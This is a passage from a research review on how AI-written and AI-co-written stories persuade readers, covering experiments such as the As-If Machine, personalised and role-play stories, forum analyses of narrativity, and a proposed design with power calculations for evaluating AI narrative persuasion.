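| Comparison | Closeness, science funding | Closeness, satellites | Attitudes, science funding | Attitudes, satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine against expert story | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) |
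| Machine against unrelated writing | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |
| Expert story against unrelated writing | 0.44 | 0.52 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The effect on satellite attitudes is large. Measured against unrelated writing, it is nearly three times the average of 0.24 that Rahmani and colleagues found for stories measured against an unrelated message or none. On individual questions scored from 0 to 100, including ones about spending and about voting against candidates who had cut funding, the machine group averaged 7 to 12 points higher than the group that read the expert story.

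For science funding, the AI made the issue feel much closer but had little effect on attitudes. It did better than the expert story, but this is weak evidence of persuasion because people who read the expert story were slightly less supportive than people who had written about celebrities or coloured sounds.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people's views on science funding were more settled than their views on satellite cybersecurity. National news outlets had mentioned science funding about 30 times as often over the previous two years, and in the comparison groups political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes towards it, against 0.7% for satellite cybersecurity. The AI raised support for science funding by 0.21 standard deviations, compared with unrelated writing, among people who knew little about the topic, but made no difference among the rest.

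The two experiments also measured attitudes differently, which could explain part of the gap. The satellite experiment used seven questions, while the science experiment used only two. For one of those two, participants said what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. The average answer was 17% to 19%, with a standard deviation of more than 20 points, so many people were probably guessing. Guesses add random variation, which makes a standardised effect smaller.

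### Closeness, absorption and attitudes

To estimate how the machine changed attitudes, Ashkinaze and colleagues combined both experiments and compared the machine with the expert stories in a mediation analysis. They assumed that closeness comes first and makes a story more absorbing. The machine raised closeness by 0.37 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of closeness went with attitudes that were 0.42 more supportive. The estimated effects on attitudes were:

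- through closeness alone, 0.37 × 0.42 ≈ 0.15
- through closeness and then transportation, 0.37 × 0.61 × 0.21 ≈ 0.05
- through transportation alone, 0.01 × 0.21 ≈ 0.00

Together these account for 59% of the machine's advantage over the expert stories, and closeness alone carries about three quarters of that share.

Evaluations that measure only transportation can miss a story's effect on closeness. In the science experiment, participants found the machine's stories about as absorbing as the expert one (a difference of 0.10, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.26), but closeness rose by 0.36, which was the main effect of the machine's stories. A story about a child with cancer can be gripping without making readers feel that research budgets affect them.

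Like other mediation analyses, however, this one does not show that closeness changes attitudes, because the researchers did not randomise closeness. Some questions also overlap. A person who says satellite cybersecurity is relevant to their life (closeness) will probably also say it is important to them personally (attitude).

The expert stories allow a rough check. They raised closeness by 0.44 and 0.52 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing. Within the two comparison groups, each standard deviation of closeness went with attitudes that were 0.44 more supportive for science funding and 0.57 for satellites. If closeness caused all of that, the expert stories should have changed attitudes by

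0.44 × 0.44 ≈ 0.19 for science funding

0.52 × 0.57 ≈ 0.30 for satellites

The actual differences were −0.06 and 0.12. Both predictions are above the confidence intervals, whose upper limits are about 0.09 and 0.28. Either closeness has less influence than the correlations suggest, or the expert stories also put some readers off. Similarly, the machine's effect on closeness should have raised support for science funding by 0.33 compared with unrelated writing, but support rose by only 0.10.

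The order of closeness and transportation is also uncertain. Ashkinaze and colleagues report that the machine's link with transportation disappears when they adjust for closeness, while its link with closeness remains when they adjust for transportation. But a model that assumes no order fits the data equally well, although closeness still accounts for more of the effect in that model. The transportation scores are also not fully comparable, because one group rated a story it had written and the other rated a story it had read.

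### What the comparisons leave mixed together

The AI's stories were personal, were written with participants' help, and described different events from the expert stories. Any of these differences could explain the AI's advantage, and Ashkinaze and colleagues say they did not separate their effects. The difference in content was greatest for science funding, where the AI group imagined their own medical care getting worse and the expert group read about someone else's cure.

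The satellite stories had more similar content, but the machine's instructions included the little-known fact that banks and power grids rely on satellites to keep their clocks synchronised. About a third of the comments on what had worked were about discovering a dependence on satellites, often for card payments. Much of the persuasive effect may therefore have come from the information, and a leaflet with the same facts might have been as persuasive, but neither experiment had a group that read one.

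The group that wrote stories about celebrities, an unrelated topic, shows that using the AI was not enough by itself to produce the effect. But these participants learned nothing about the issue, so even a plain argument might have persuaded them more than their stories did.

The Autocompleter may have mattered less than the opening and the act of imagining what came next. Participants accepted only 4,068 of its 23,496 suggestions, and those who accepted more did not feel closer to the issue or hold more supportive attitudes. Ashkinaze and colleagues argue that co-writing carries less risk of misuse than reading AI-generated content because writers can reject suggestions. But if people who reject most suggestions are just as likely to change their minds, being able to reject them does little to protect writers from the influence of whoever chose the scenario.

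Participants' complaints suggest that personal detail has drawbacks. Many found the 14-month wait unrealistic, and one called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some who wrote about science funding became so focused on their own medical problem that they stopped thinking about the policy. In the satellite experiment, one participant's suggestions included a phone call to an aunt who had died.

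### Personalising the story alone

A better test of personalisation compares personalised AI-written stories with AI-written stories that aren't personalised. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) did this with American parents. One group read a factual report on two possible climates in 2050. Another read a letter about the same two futures from an unnamed person living in 2050. A third read one in the voice of their own child, which GPT-4 wrote using the child's name, age, gender and location.

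Both letters increased empathy with people living in 2050, but neither reliably changed support for climate policy or donations to a tree-planting charity. On a seven-point scale, policy support was 0.01 points lower than the report group's after the stranger's letter and 0.05 points lower after the child's. The child's letter did not make climate change feel closer on the two questions that measured this. Both letters also made the better future seem less likely, which may have offset the gain in empathy.

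The analysis covers only the 1,654 parents who opened both futures, including 659 readers of the report and 480 readers of the child's letter. More people seem to have given up on the letters, so the remaining groups may have differed in their interest in the climate. Still, the result suggests that adding a familiar name is not enough. The As-If Machine used details of people's routines and worries, which may matter more. Many people also have firm views on climate change, as they may on science funding.

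Personalising a story can make it feel more relevant to the reader. *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (Quan, Olalere and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 31 older adults, who each read four AI-written stories about health habits, two of them based on the reader's own goals and difficulties. On seven-point scales, participants rated the personalised stories 0.58 points more relevant and 0.40 points easier to relate to, but not reliably higher for empathy. The study did not measure beliefs, so it does not show whether the personalised stories were more persuasive.

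One experiment with personalised stories did find a change in belief. In *Perfectly to a Tee*, Bhattacharjee, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people aged 18 to 25 to choose a negative thought they often had, such as that they were achieving less than others, and to describe their situation. Half then read a human-written story about someone who had learned to manage the same thought. The other half read a version that GPT-4 had rewritten to fit their description while keeping the same coping strategies.

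| Participants | Fall in belief after the human-written story | Fall in belief after the personalised AI version |
|---|---|---|
| 174 online workers | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 172 students | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The difference was statistically significant for the online workers but not for the students. Combining the two groups gives the personalised version an advantage of about 0.27 points on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.04 to 0.50. GPT-4 changed the wording as well as the circumstances, and the online workers, at least, rated its versions as clearer about their lessons, so the advantage could come from the rewording rather than the personalisation. The participants also had good reason to want to stop believing the thought, so the experiment provides little evidence about stories that challenge opinions people want to keep.

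Some participants found their story so closely tailored that it seemed artificial. The text introduced it as another person's experience, and they doubted that a stranger had been through exactly what they had just described. The As-If Machine avoids this problem because its stories are openly about the participant. A campaigner who sent each resident a different "true story" about the Mill Street hospital would have the same problem, especially if neighbours compared their versions.

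### Taking part in the story

Writing with an AI system can change opinions even without a story. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant influenced what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Part of the As-If Machine's effect could likewise come from people putting a view into their own words.

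In role-play, people take an active part in a story about somebody else. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026), participants played a refugee in six scenes, such as leaving home or reaching a border, while a model guided them and asked what they thought and felt. Other participants talked with the model about refugees' experiences, received factual corrections of their concerns, or chatted about cats and dogs.

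Among 554 people in the United Kingdom, role-play raised willingness to support refugees by 9.7 points out of 100 and support for refugee policies by 5.7 points, compared with the chat about pets. Factual corrections raised them by 1.1 and 1.3 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. In a smaller experiment in Kenya, role-play again had the largest effect on willingness to support refugees (12.6 points), but corrections did about as well on policy (6.4 points against 6.0).

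The British result seems to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues' trial, in which facts were more persuasive than storytelling. But the fact-based conversations in that trial moved opinions by more than 10 points, so the British corrections were a much weaker comparison. The role-play also lasted twelve rounds, twice as many as the corrections. Bashardoust and colleagues found that the effect on willingness to support refugees remained after they adjusted for conversation length. Because more engaged people may have talked for longer, this adjustment does not settle whether length explains the effect, but randomly assigning different lengths would.

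It is unclear how long the effect lasts. In a third experiment, the role-play group was still 5.9 points more willing to support refugees and 9.6 points more supportive of refugee policies two weeks later, but neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. All the As-If Machine's results come from questions asked immediately after the writing.

People may also return to an interactive story or an AI companion many times, which a single-session test cannot reproduce. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment in which repeated exposure to a model that sought a personal relationship with users raised their belief that AI is conscious by 4.9 percentage points, while a single exposure had no reliable effect (0.9 points). This evidence is indirect, because the model told no story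 and the belief was about AI itself, but a single-session test could similarly underestimate the persuasive effect of a story that continues for weeks.

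## What can be measured from the text alone

A model can write stories much faster than researchers can recruit people to read them. Software can score a story's features in seconds, and these scores would save a great deal of time and money if they predicted how far the story changes readers' beliefs. Researchers have mostly compared the scores with data that are easier to collect than changes in belief, such as reactions on a forum or ratings by a few annotators.

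### Story features and success on ChangeMyView

On ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Anyone whose view changes replies with a delta symbol (Δ) to the comment that changed it, and these replies form a public record of persuasion.

*ARGUS* used 620 posts and comments from 100 discussions that contained many stories. Seven students marked each text as a story or not, and groups of three or four rated six narrative features from 1 to 5. The students often disagreed about what counted as a story, but some were consistently stricter than others, so the paper used the share of students who saw a story in a text as a measure of how story-like it was (its narrativity).

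The researchers then trained small language models to predict these ratings. The story model matched the students' majority verdict on 88% of the 124 texts held back for testing. They applied the models to 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015 and tested which scores correlated with deltas, adjusting for comment length and for differences between commenters and between posters.

Comments with higher narrativity were more likely to earn a delta, with each additional standard deviation multiplying the odds by 1.57. Only about 1% of comments earned a delta, so this is roughly the difference between a 1% and a 1.6% chance. The table gives the odds ratios for five of the six features, because the sixth, world making, was too rare to analyse. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was associated with earning a delta.

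| Feature | What it means | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Odds ratio, present against absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Missing details about past events intrigue the reader | 1.82 | 2.05 |
| Suspense | Hints about future events delay the resolution | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Event sequencing | Events follow an order in time | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| Agency | Clearly defined characters drive the action | 1.03 | 1.17 |
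| Surprise | Unexpected information changes the reader's understanding | 0.89 | 1.51 |

The researchers suggest that a little surprise helps, but a lot disrupts the reader's engagement. Alternatively, the model may have been unable to separate surprise from curiosity and suspense. It included all the features at once, and the margins of error for curiosity and surprise were more than three times the margin for overall narrativity, which often happens when predictors overlap. Because the result changes direction with the scoring method, it is weak grounds for advising writers to avoid surprise.

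Earlier analyses found a much weaker link between telling stories and earning a delta. *Where Do People Tell Stories Online?* (Antoniak, Mire and colleagues, 2023) introduced StorySeeker, a story detector that looks for a sequence of events involving one or more people. *Storytelling in Argumentative Discussions* (Nabhani, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the same collection of ChangeMyView comments. It found stories in 5.06% of the comments that earned a delta and 4.63% of the others, an odds ratio of about 1.10. Users who had never earned a delta told slightly more stories than the most successful users.

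The yes-or-no label was of little use in that analysis, but in *ARGUS* it also predicted success, with an odds ratio of 1.86. The two projects used different detectors, and only *ARGUS* adjusted for length and author. Nobody has tested which difference matters. The *ARGUS* models were also trained on discussions in which 43% of the texts were stories, so they may be less accurate on ordinary comments, where stories are much rarer.

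### Why the forum cannot show that stories caused the change

Commenters choose when to tell a story. Suppose a nurse joins a discussion about closing a hospital. She is more likely than other commenters to have a story, and she also knows more about emergency care. If she earns a delta, the reason may be her knowledge rather than her story. Adjusting for differences between commenters removes only what stays the same across each person's comments. It may not account for the nurse's knowledge, because she may have no special knowledge in her next discussion, about music.

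How well stories do also depends on the topic. Antoniak and colleagues found that comments with stories did relatively well in discussions of drug legalisation, where few people told them. Stories were common in discussions of social norms, but comments containing them were less likely to win there. An overall association between storytelling and winning therefore mixes the effect of storytelling with differences between topics.

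Success also depends on how a conversation develops. *Winning Arguments* (2016), which introduced this collection of discussions, found that some back-and-forth with the poster was associated with a higher chance of success, but that posters seldom changed their view in very long exchanges. A poster who is already wavering may ask more questions and draw out more personal stories. Many comments without a delta may be jokes or quick replies that were never meant to persuade. Such comments would score low on narrativity and make stories look more effective than they are.

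A delta shows that someone chose to announce a change of mind, on a forum for people who have asked to be challenged, but it doesn't measure how far their belief moved. Annotators' ratings have a similar limit. *StoryARG* (Falk and Lapesa, 2023) found that annotators considered stories more effective in an argument when the stories illustrated a solution to a problem, but it did not measure whether those stories changed anyone's beliefs.

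### How AI fiction differs from human fiction

Text measures are better suited to describing how models write. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had a model infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the originals, this gave 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words. Another model then answered 304 questions about each story, and its answers agreed well with people's on a sample of 240.

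Narrators spelled out the theme in 77% of the AI stories, compared with 52% of the human ones. The AI stories were also tidier, with no subplots in 79% of them compared with 57% of the human stories, and fewer had a morally ambivalent protagonist (38% compared with 59%). The differences were not limited to wording. When Russell and colleagues had a model remove clichés and overwritten passages from 278 stories, a classifier that ignored style could still identify them almost as well.

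This could make the stories either more or less persuasive. A model's version of Marta's story might end with her reflecting that every town needs a hospital close by. The extended elaboration likelihood model predicts that such an obvious message would provoke objections, but the message would also reach readers who might otherwise have thought the story was about a father and daughter. Russell and colleagues studied only texts, so their results cannot show which effect is larger.

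Some of the tidiness may come from post-training, the stages of training that turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of one model, OLMo 32B, saved at successive stages. Each version continued the same unfinished stories, including 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, and a classifier labelled the emotion in every sentence.

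| Emotion in continuations of *New Yorker* stories | Human author | Model before post-training | Model after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Post-training reduced drama from above the human level to well below it. The final model also moved between topics in more even steps than the human authors, and its style barely changed with the kind of story it was continuing. Three other model families showed a similar loss of conflict, surprise and curiosity.

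Together, this finding and *ARGUS* do not show that post-training removes the curiosity that makes stories persuasive, because the two projects measured different things. Li, Zhu and colleagues counted sentences that express surprise or curiosity, while the *ARGUS* students judged whether missing information would intrigue a reader. A calm sentence such as "She never told him where the money came from" could score low on the first measure and high on the second. Li, Zhu and colleagues also did not test readers and make no claim about quality. In Sears and Weisberg's experiment, readers found ChatGPT's stories more absorbing than the human ones, so a story that a classifier rates as flat may still hold readers' interest.

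### Steering a story towards a planned effect

If software can estimate suspense, a model can also use the estimate while it writes. Models can make stories more suspenseful. In *Creating Suspenseful Stories*, a 2024 study of planned plots, 90 people compared 30 pairs of AI-written stories. One story in each pair contained clues that the hero was about to fail. About 58% of responses favoured the version with clues, 11% favoured the version without, and the rest were ties.

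In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) planned the whole course of a reader's response. They had a model score each passage of 1,733 human-written stories for suspense, from 0 to 100. They then trained a second model on these scores to predict how suspenseful the next passage of an unfinished story should be. A third model wrote six versions of that passage, and the scoring model picked the one closest to the prediction. They did the same for humour, using stand-up comedy.

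The method brought the rise and fall of suspense or humour 12% to 35% closer to that of human-written texts, mostly with little loss of coherence. However, the same scoring model selected the passages and measured the improvement. Choosing the best of six passages by an imperfect score tends to pick ones that score better than they should, so readers would probably notice a smaller improvement.

Li, Kapadia and colleagues checked the scores against people's judgements. When two passages scored within 10 points of each other, people's ratings could not reliably confirm which was more suspenseful or funny. When two continuations scored more than 20 points apart, the model agreed with the majority of five people about which was closer to the human original in 82.5% of suspense comparisons and 72.2% of humour comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

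### Language models as judges and simulated readers

An evaluator could ask a language model how absorbing a story is. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, recommend developing measures of specific narrative attributes instead of a single benchmark for narrative quality. Even specific attributes can be difficult for a model to judge. In *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models*, the model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.51 on average. In *ARGUS*, Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, did worse than the small trained models on every feature, and its ratings of agency were typically off by more than three points on a five-point scale. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator would need to check their ratings against people's first.

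Few researchers have compared text features with readers' absorption. Appel and colleagues linked absorption to pronouns, and *HEART-felt Narratives* (2024) combined AI analysis of personal stories with readers' answers to a version of the short Transportation Scale. It also asked readers whether they had been through something similar and how much they resembled the narrator, which nobody can determine from the story alone. Neither study tested whether an automated score predicts how much a story changes its readers' beliefs.

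A rough calculation shows how much could be lost between a score and a belief. Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.51 with how absorbing people find stories, and absorption correlates with beliefs at 0.26, as in van Laer and colleagues' meta-analysis. If the scores have no other connection with beliefs, the correlation between the two would be

0.51 × 0.26 ≈ 0.13

If a campaigner has 50 drafts whose true effects vary with a standard deviation of 2 points on a 0–100 scale, the best draft would be about 4.5 points more persuasive than the average one. The highest-scoring draft would be only about 0.6 points more persuasive than average, assuming the correlation of 0.13 also holds between stories.

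Simulating readers gives a more direct estimate. The evaluator describes a person to a model, gives it the story, and has it answer the questionnaire as that person would. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, often better than human experts. Some of those experiments were unpublished, so the model could not have memorized all the results.

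Predicting the size of an effect is harder. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, gave models the same information as participants in a survey experiment that measured how accurate people thought claims were. The models reproduced several effects in the right direction, but the sizes varied between models and did not consistently match the human results. The conditions that made the effects stronger or weaker also differed between models.

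That is a serious limitation for research on stories, where the important differences are small. A simulation could correctly predict that Marta's story will increase support for the hospital but still be too inaccurate to show whether it beats an argument by 3 points or by none. Simulated readers may also repeat what models have learned about the power of storytelling. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) goes further, arguing that models cannot stand in for people in situations too far from their training data, which might include a new kind of interactive story.

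### Useful checks before people read the stories

Automated measures are most useful for preparing an experiment. Software can reject drafts that are too long, omit a required event or state a message that the story was supposed to imply. If the experiment compares a suspenseful version with a calm one, a score gap of more than 20 points would be reasonable evidence that the texts differ as intended, although readers would still have to confirm it in a manipulation check. The evaluator can also count factual claims to check that a story and an argument contain similar amounts of information.

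Simulated readers can help test the questionnaire. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses them to find problems in an experiment's materials before people answer the questions. A simulated resident might reveal that "I support the hospital" could mean either opposing its closure or wanting more money for it. The evaluator can then fix the wording without relying on the simulation's estimate of the story's effect.

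The evaluator should also test some low-scoring drafts on readers. If readers see only high-scoring stories, the evaluator cannot tell whether the score predicts persuasion, and the average effect will no longer represent the stories the model normally writes.

Even a much better score could not replace testing with readers, because the same words affect people differently. Xu and colleagues' childcare story absorbed Prolific users more than the plain text did, but absorbed the general public less. In Chu and Liu's experiments, readers agreed less with a story's message when they thought an AI had written it. A score based only on the text would not change with the audience or with who readers thought wrote the story.

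## How to design an evaluation of AI narrative persuasion

An evaluator measures a story's persuasive effect by comparing its readers with another group, and so has to decide what the other group reads before anyone writes a story. Three comparisons are useful, each for answering a different question.

| Question | What the AI story is compared with | Rough effect to expect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Do the model's stories change beliefs? | An unrelated AI story | 0.2 to 0.35 |
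| Does telling it as a story add anything? | An AI argument for the same position | About 0.13, perhaps zero for beliefs |
| Does the model write more persuasive stories than people do? | A human story for the same position | About zero |

The first two expectations come from the meta-analyses of human-written stories. The third comes from *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pooled studies of AI-written and human-written persuasive messages. It found a difference in persuasiveness of 0.02 between the two (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Results varied a lot between studies (I² = 76%), so a particular model on a particular task could do much better or worse than people.

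Evaluators can easily mistake evidence about one of these questions for an answer to another. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, warn that two messages can both be highly persuasive with little difference between them. An evaluator who finds that a model's stories and arguments are equally persuasive has therefore not shown that the stories are harmless. Finding that the stories are only as persuasive as human-written ones doesn't show this either, because a model can produce thousands of stories in the time a person takes to write one.

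For judging risk, the comparison with an unrelated story should come first, because it measures how much the AI-written story changes readers' views. The experiment should be large enough to detect the difference between the story and an argument, since that is the smallest difference the evaluator has good reason to expect.

### The groups of readers

The core design varies both the form and the author of the text, so each of four groups reads something different: an AI-written story, an AI-written argument, a human-written story or a human-written argument. A fifth group, the control, reads an AI-written story about something unrelated.

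The human arguments help the evaluator interpret a win for the AI stories. If the model's stories beat people's by 0.1 and its arguments also beat people's by 0.1, the model's advantage is in persuasive writing generally and isn't specific to stories. The difference between the two advantages has a standard error about 1.4 times as large as that of either one, so estimating it precisely takes a larger sample, and the evaluator should treat it as exploratory.

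The control group also reads a story, because people who read nothing would be less tired, and might be in a different mood, when they answered the questions. If an AI writes the control story, any suspicion of AI authorship affects the AI story group and the control group about equally.

Every group should cover the same positions. A workable set is 25 issues with a text for each side, which gives 50 positions. On one issue, for example, half of the texts might support keeping small-town hospitals open and half merging them into larger ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a politically balanced set of positions. Balance prevents the result from depending on whether the model is better at defending one side of politics, and it keeps the experiment from pushing all participants the same way. The set should include both familiar and unfamiliar issues, since the As-If Machine changed attitudes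 mainly among people who knew little about the issue. An evaluator who tested only obscure issues would probably overestimate the model's influence on familiar ones.

Each participant should read only one text. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* proposes giving each person only part of a large set of items, sometimes more than 100, because fatigue can make their answers less valid. Persuasive stories give a further reason to limit reading, because someone who has just answered questions about, say, hospitals will look for the message in a second story.

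### Who writes the texts, and on what instructions

The model and the human writers should receive the same brief, which specifies the position, form, audience and length range. A range such as 600 to 800 words works better than a maximum. When Appel and colleagues set only an upper limit, their students wrote much longer stories than ChatGPT did.

The evaluator also needs a rule for rejecting texts. Ten of the first 100 students in that study did not follow the instructions (nine left out the title and one wrote far too much), and the researchers recruited ten more to replace them. An evaluator can reasonably reject texts that break the brief if the rule applies equally to the model, but should not reject dull ones unless the aim is to measure how persuasive the model's best drafts are. In the main experiment, the evaluator should use the first draft that meets the brief.

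The human writers must not use AI. Appel and colleagues kept theirs offline in a laboratory and had an experimenter watch for phones. Professional writers working from home for several days would produce better stories but would be harder to supervise. In either case, the evaluator should report who the writers were, how long they had and what they earned, because a result such as "as persuasive as a human" is hard to interpret without that information.

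An evaluation that tells the model to persuade measures only deliberate influence. Poungpeth and colleagues observe that earlier research on AI persuasion has concentrated on models explicitly instructed to persuade and overlooked everyday use. A parent who asks for a bedtime story set in a hospital has not asked for an opinion about hospital closures, but the story may still convey one. To test for this, an additional group could read stories that the model wrote from a neutral premise. Since nobody chose a position for these stories, the evaluator would ask people who have not seen the results to record which side, if any, each story favours.

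### The authorship label

The evaluator should randomise the authorship label independently of the actual author. In each of the four main groups, half of the readers see no label, a quarter see a label crediting an AI and a quarter see one crediting a person. The main results come from the readers who see no label, as people do when they come across an undisclosed AI story.

Showing some readers a label helps answer whether an AI label weakens stories more than arguments, which earlier experiments left open. The same texts appear under both labels, so differences in quality between texts largely cancel out and the comparison needs fewer readers.

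Some of these labels are false. To avoid deception, an evaluator can show accurate labels to some readers of AI texts and no label to the rest. The evaluator can then estimate what a disclosure rule would do, but cannot learn how readers respond when somebody presents a model's story as a person's.

### Matching a story with an argument

If the argument contains more facts than the story, those facts could explain a difference in how much the two persuade readers, as they could in Hackenburg and colleagues' trial.

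To produce a matched pair, the evaluator writes a short fact sheet for the position. For the hospital, it might list the fifty-minute drive to the next emergency department, the cost of extra ambulances and the number of stroke patients per year. The model then writes a story and an argument. Both must include every fact and fall within the same length range. Software can count the words and factual claims, and a person should check that both texts support the same position equally clearly.

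The difficulty is that some facts do not belong in a story. Here is Marta's story with one more item from the fact sheet:

> "You were lucky," the doctor told her. "The next emergency department is fifty minutes away, and closing this one would save less than the county would have to spend on extra ambulances."

The facts now match those in the argument, but the doctor is making a speech. Readers no longer have to work out why the four minutes mattered, and they will probably notice that the author is trying to persuade them. Stating the conclusion would make the match closer but leave even less of the story. Adding the story's details to the argument creates a similar problem, because an argument that includes Marta, her father and the kitchen floor is partly a story. More generally, Marusich and colleagues note that it is hard to write texts that differ only in how persuasive they are,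 because a technique such as flowery language also changes other things about the text.

An evaluator can at least check how much narrative remains after matching. Readers, or a classifier like the ones in *ARGUS*, can rate each text's narrativity on a scale. If the matched stories score much lower than stories the model writes freely, matching has removed too much of the narrative. The *ARGUS* classifiers were trained on forum posts, so the evaluator should compare their scores with people's ratings before relying on them for 700-word fiction.

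Since no single comparison solves this problem, the evaluation should include two. In the matched comparison, the story and the argument use the same fact sheet. In the best-effort comparison, the model chooses its own facts and writes the most persuasive story and the most persuasive argument it can, with only position and length kept the same. The matched comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the form. The best-effort comparison measures what a campaigner would get from the model, so the four main groups should use it.

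The two results are more informative together. If the argument wins the best-effort comparison by 0.15 but the matched texts tie, its advantage probably came from the extra facts it had room for. If the story wins the best-effort comparison but loses the matched one, including the fact sheet's contents may have weakened it as a story, and low narrativity ratings would support that explanation.

### How many stories and how many readers

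An experiment on AI stories samples both the people who might read them and the stories the model might write, but researchers usually plan only for the sampling of people. Ordinary power calculations estimate how likely a study is to detect an effect. According to *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, they give inappropriate answers when an experiment samples both people and materials, because they ignore random variation between the materials.

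Suppose each group has m texts and n readers. Let t be the standard deviation of the texts' true effects, and s the standard deviation of readers' answers. The standard error of the difference between two groups is then

SE = √(2 × (t²/m + s²/n))

More readers make only the second term smaller, and more texts make only the first term smaller. With t = 0.15, s = 1 and 500 readers per group, the results for one story and for fifty are

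one story: √(2 × (0.0225/1 + 1/500)) = √0.049 ≈ 0.22

fifty stories: √(2 × (0.0225/50 + 1/500)) = √0.0049 = 0.07

An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. The smallest effect it can reliably detect is therefore about 0.62 standard deviations with one story per group and 0.20 with fifty. The table includes other designs and converts the effects to points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25.

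| Texts per group | Readers per group | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect (d) | In points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 15.5 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.21 | 0.59 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 800, with a pretest | 0.05 | 0.13 | 3.3 |

If each group reads only one story, you can't measure a typical effect, however many readers you recruit. With fifty stories per group, 500 readers per group are about enough to compare stories with an unrelated text, but too few to compare them with arguments. Asking readers for their opinions beforehand (a pretest) roughly halves the number of readers needed. If answers before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers reduces the variance s² from 1 to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

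Ignoring t, the standard deviation in persuasiveness between stories, makes a result look much more certain than it is. Suppose AI and human stories are equally persuasive on average, and an evaluator tests one of each, with 500 readers per story. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.063, so any difference larger than 0.12 counts as statistically significant. But the true standard error for a claim about AI and human stories in general is 0.22, so the evaluator would find a "significant" difference about 58% of the time.

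The value of 0.15 for t is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how much the effects of a model's stories vary. The closest evidence is O'Keefe and Hoeken's reanalysis of the 34 comparisons between stories and plain health messages that Shen and colleagues had collected. Their 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of a similar new study should fall, ran from about −0.22 to 0.49 in units of d. This implies that the story's advantage varies between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the story and the plain message contribute equally to that variation, each has a t of about 0.12. However, the studies also differed in their topics and participants, and two stories by one model may differ less than two stories by different researchers. A pilot study with 20 stories would give a rough estimate of t for the model being tested.

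The formula also treats the texts in each group as unrelated. Every group in this design covers the same 50 positions, so the part of t that comes from some issues being easier to shift than others cancels out when groups are compared. The real standard error should therefore be somewhat smaller than the formula gives.

O'Keefe and Hoeken's wider results suggest that an evaluator is unlikely to avoid these numbers by carefully choosing one suitable issue. O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 30 choices in message design, such as using humour or presenting both sides, across 1,149 studies. For 28 of the 30, the prediction interval included both positive and negative effects, and restricting the analysis to particular kinds of message or audience hardly made the intervals more consistent.

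*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) argues that many experiments do not need dozens of texts, because five to ten can be more than enough if researchers choose them well. In this view, researchers use several texts to make sure that the effect occurs for the reason they propose, and averaging over a hundred texts with the same flaw would not do that. Simonsohn reanalysed an experiment with 20 scenarios about revealing someone's secret misdeed. On average, people found it more acceptable to reveal intentional misdeeds than unintentional ones, but nearly half of the scenarios showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a scenario about a man who had cut himself, where people may have wanted to get him help rather than see him punished.

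That advice suits a test of why stories persuade, such as the matched comparison. An evaluation of how persuasive a model's stories typically are needs many stories, because its results have to generalise to untested ones. But Simonsohn's recommendation to plot each text's result is useful in both cases. With 25 issues and 800 readers per group, each issue has about 32 readers in each group and a standard error of about 0.18. A plot could therefore reveal an issue on which the stories backfired badly, but not small differences between issues.

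### What to measure

The main outcome should be agreement with beliefs the story supports, which the evaluator writes down before seeing any results. For the hospital story, two statements might be "Small hospitals save lives that larger, more distant ones would lose" and "Small towns should keep their hospitals even if each patient costs more to treat". Readers of the argument rate the same statements as readers of the story.

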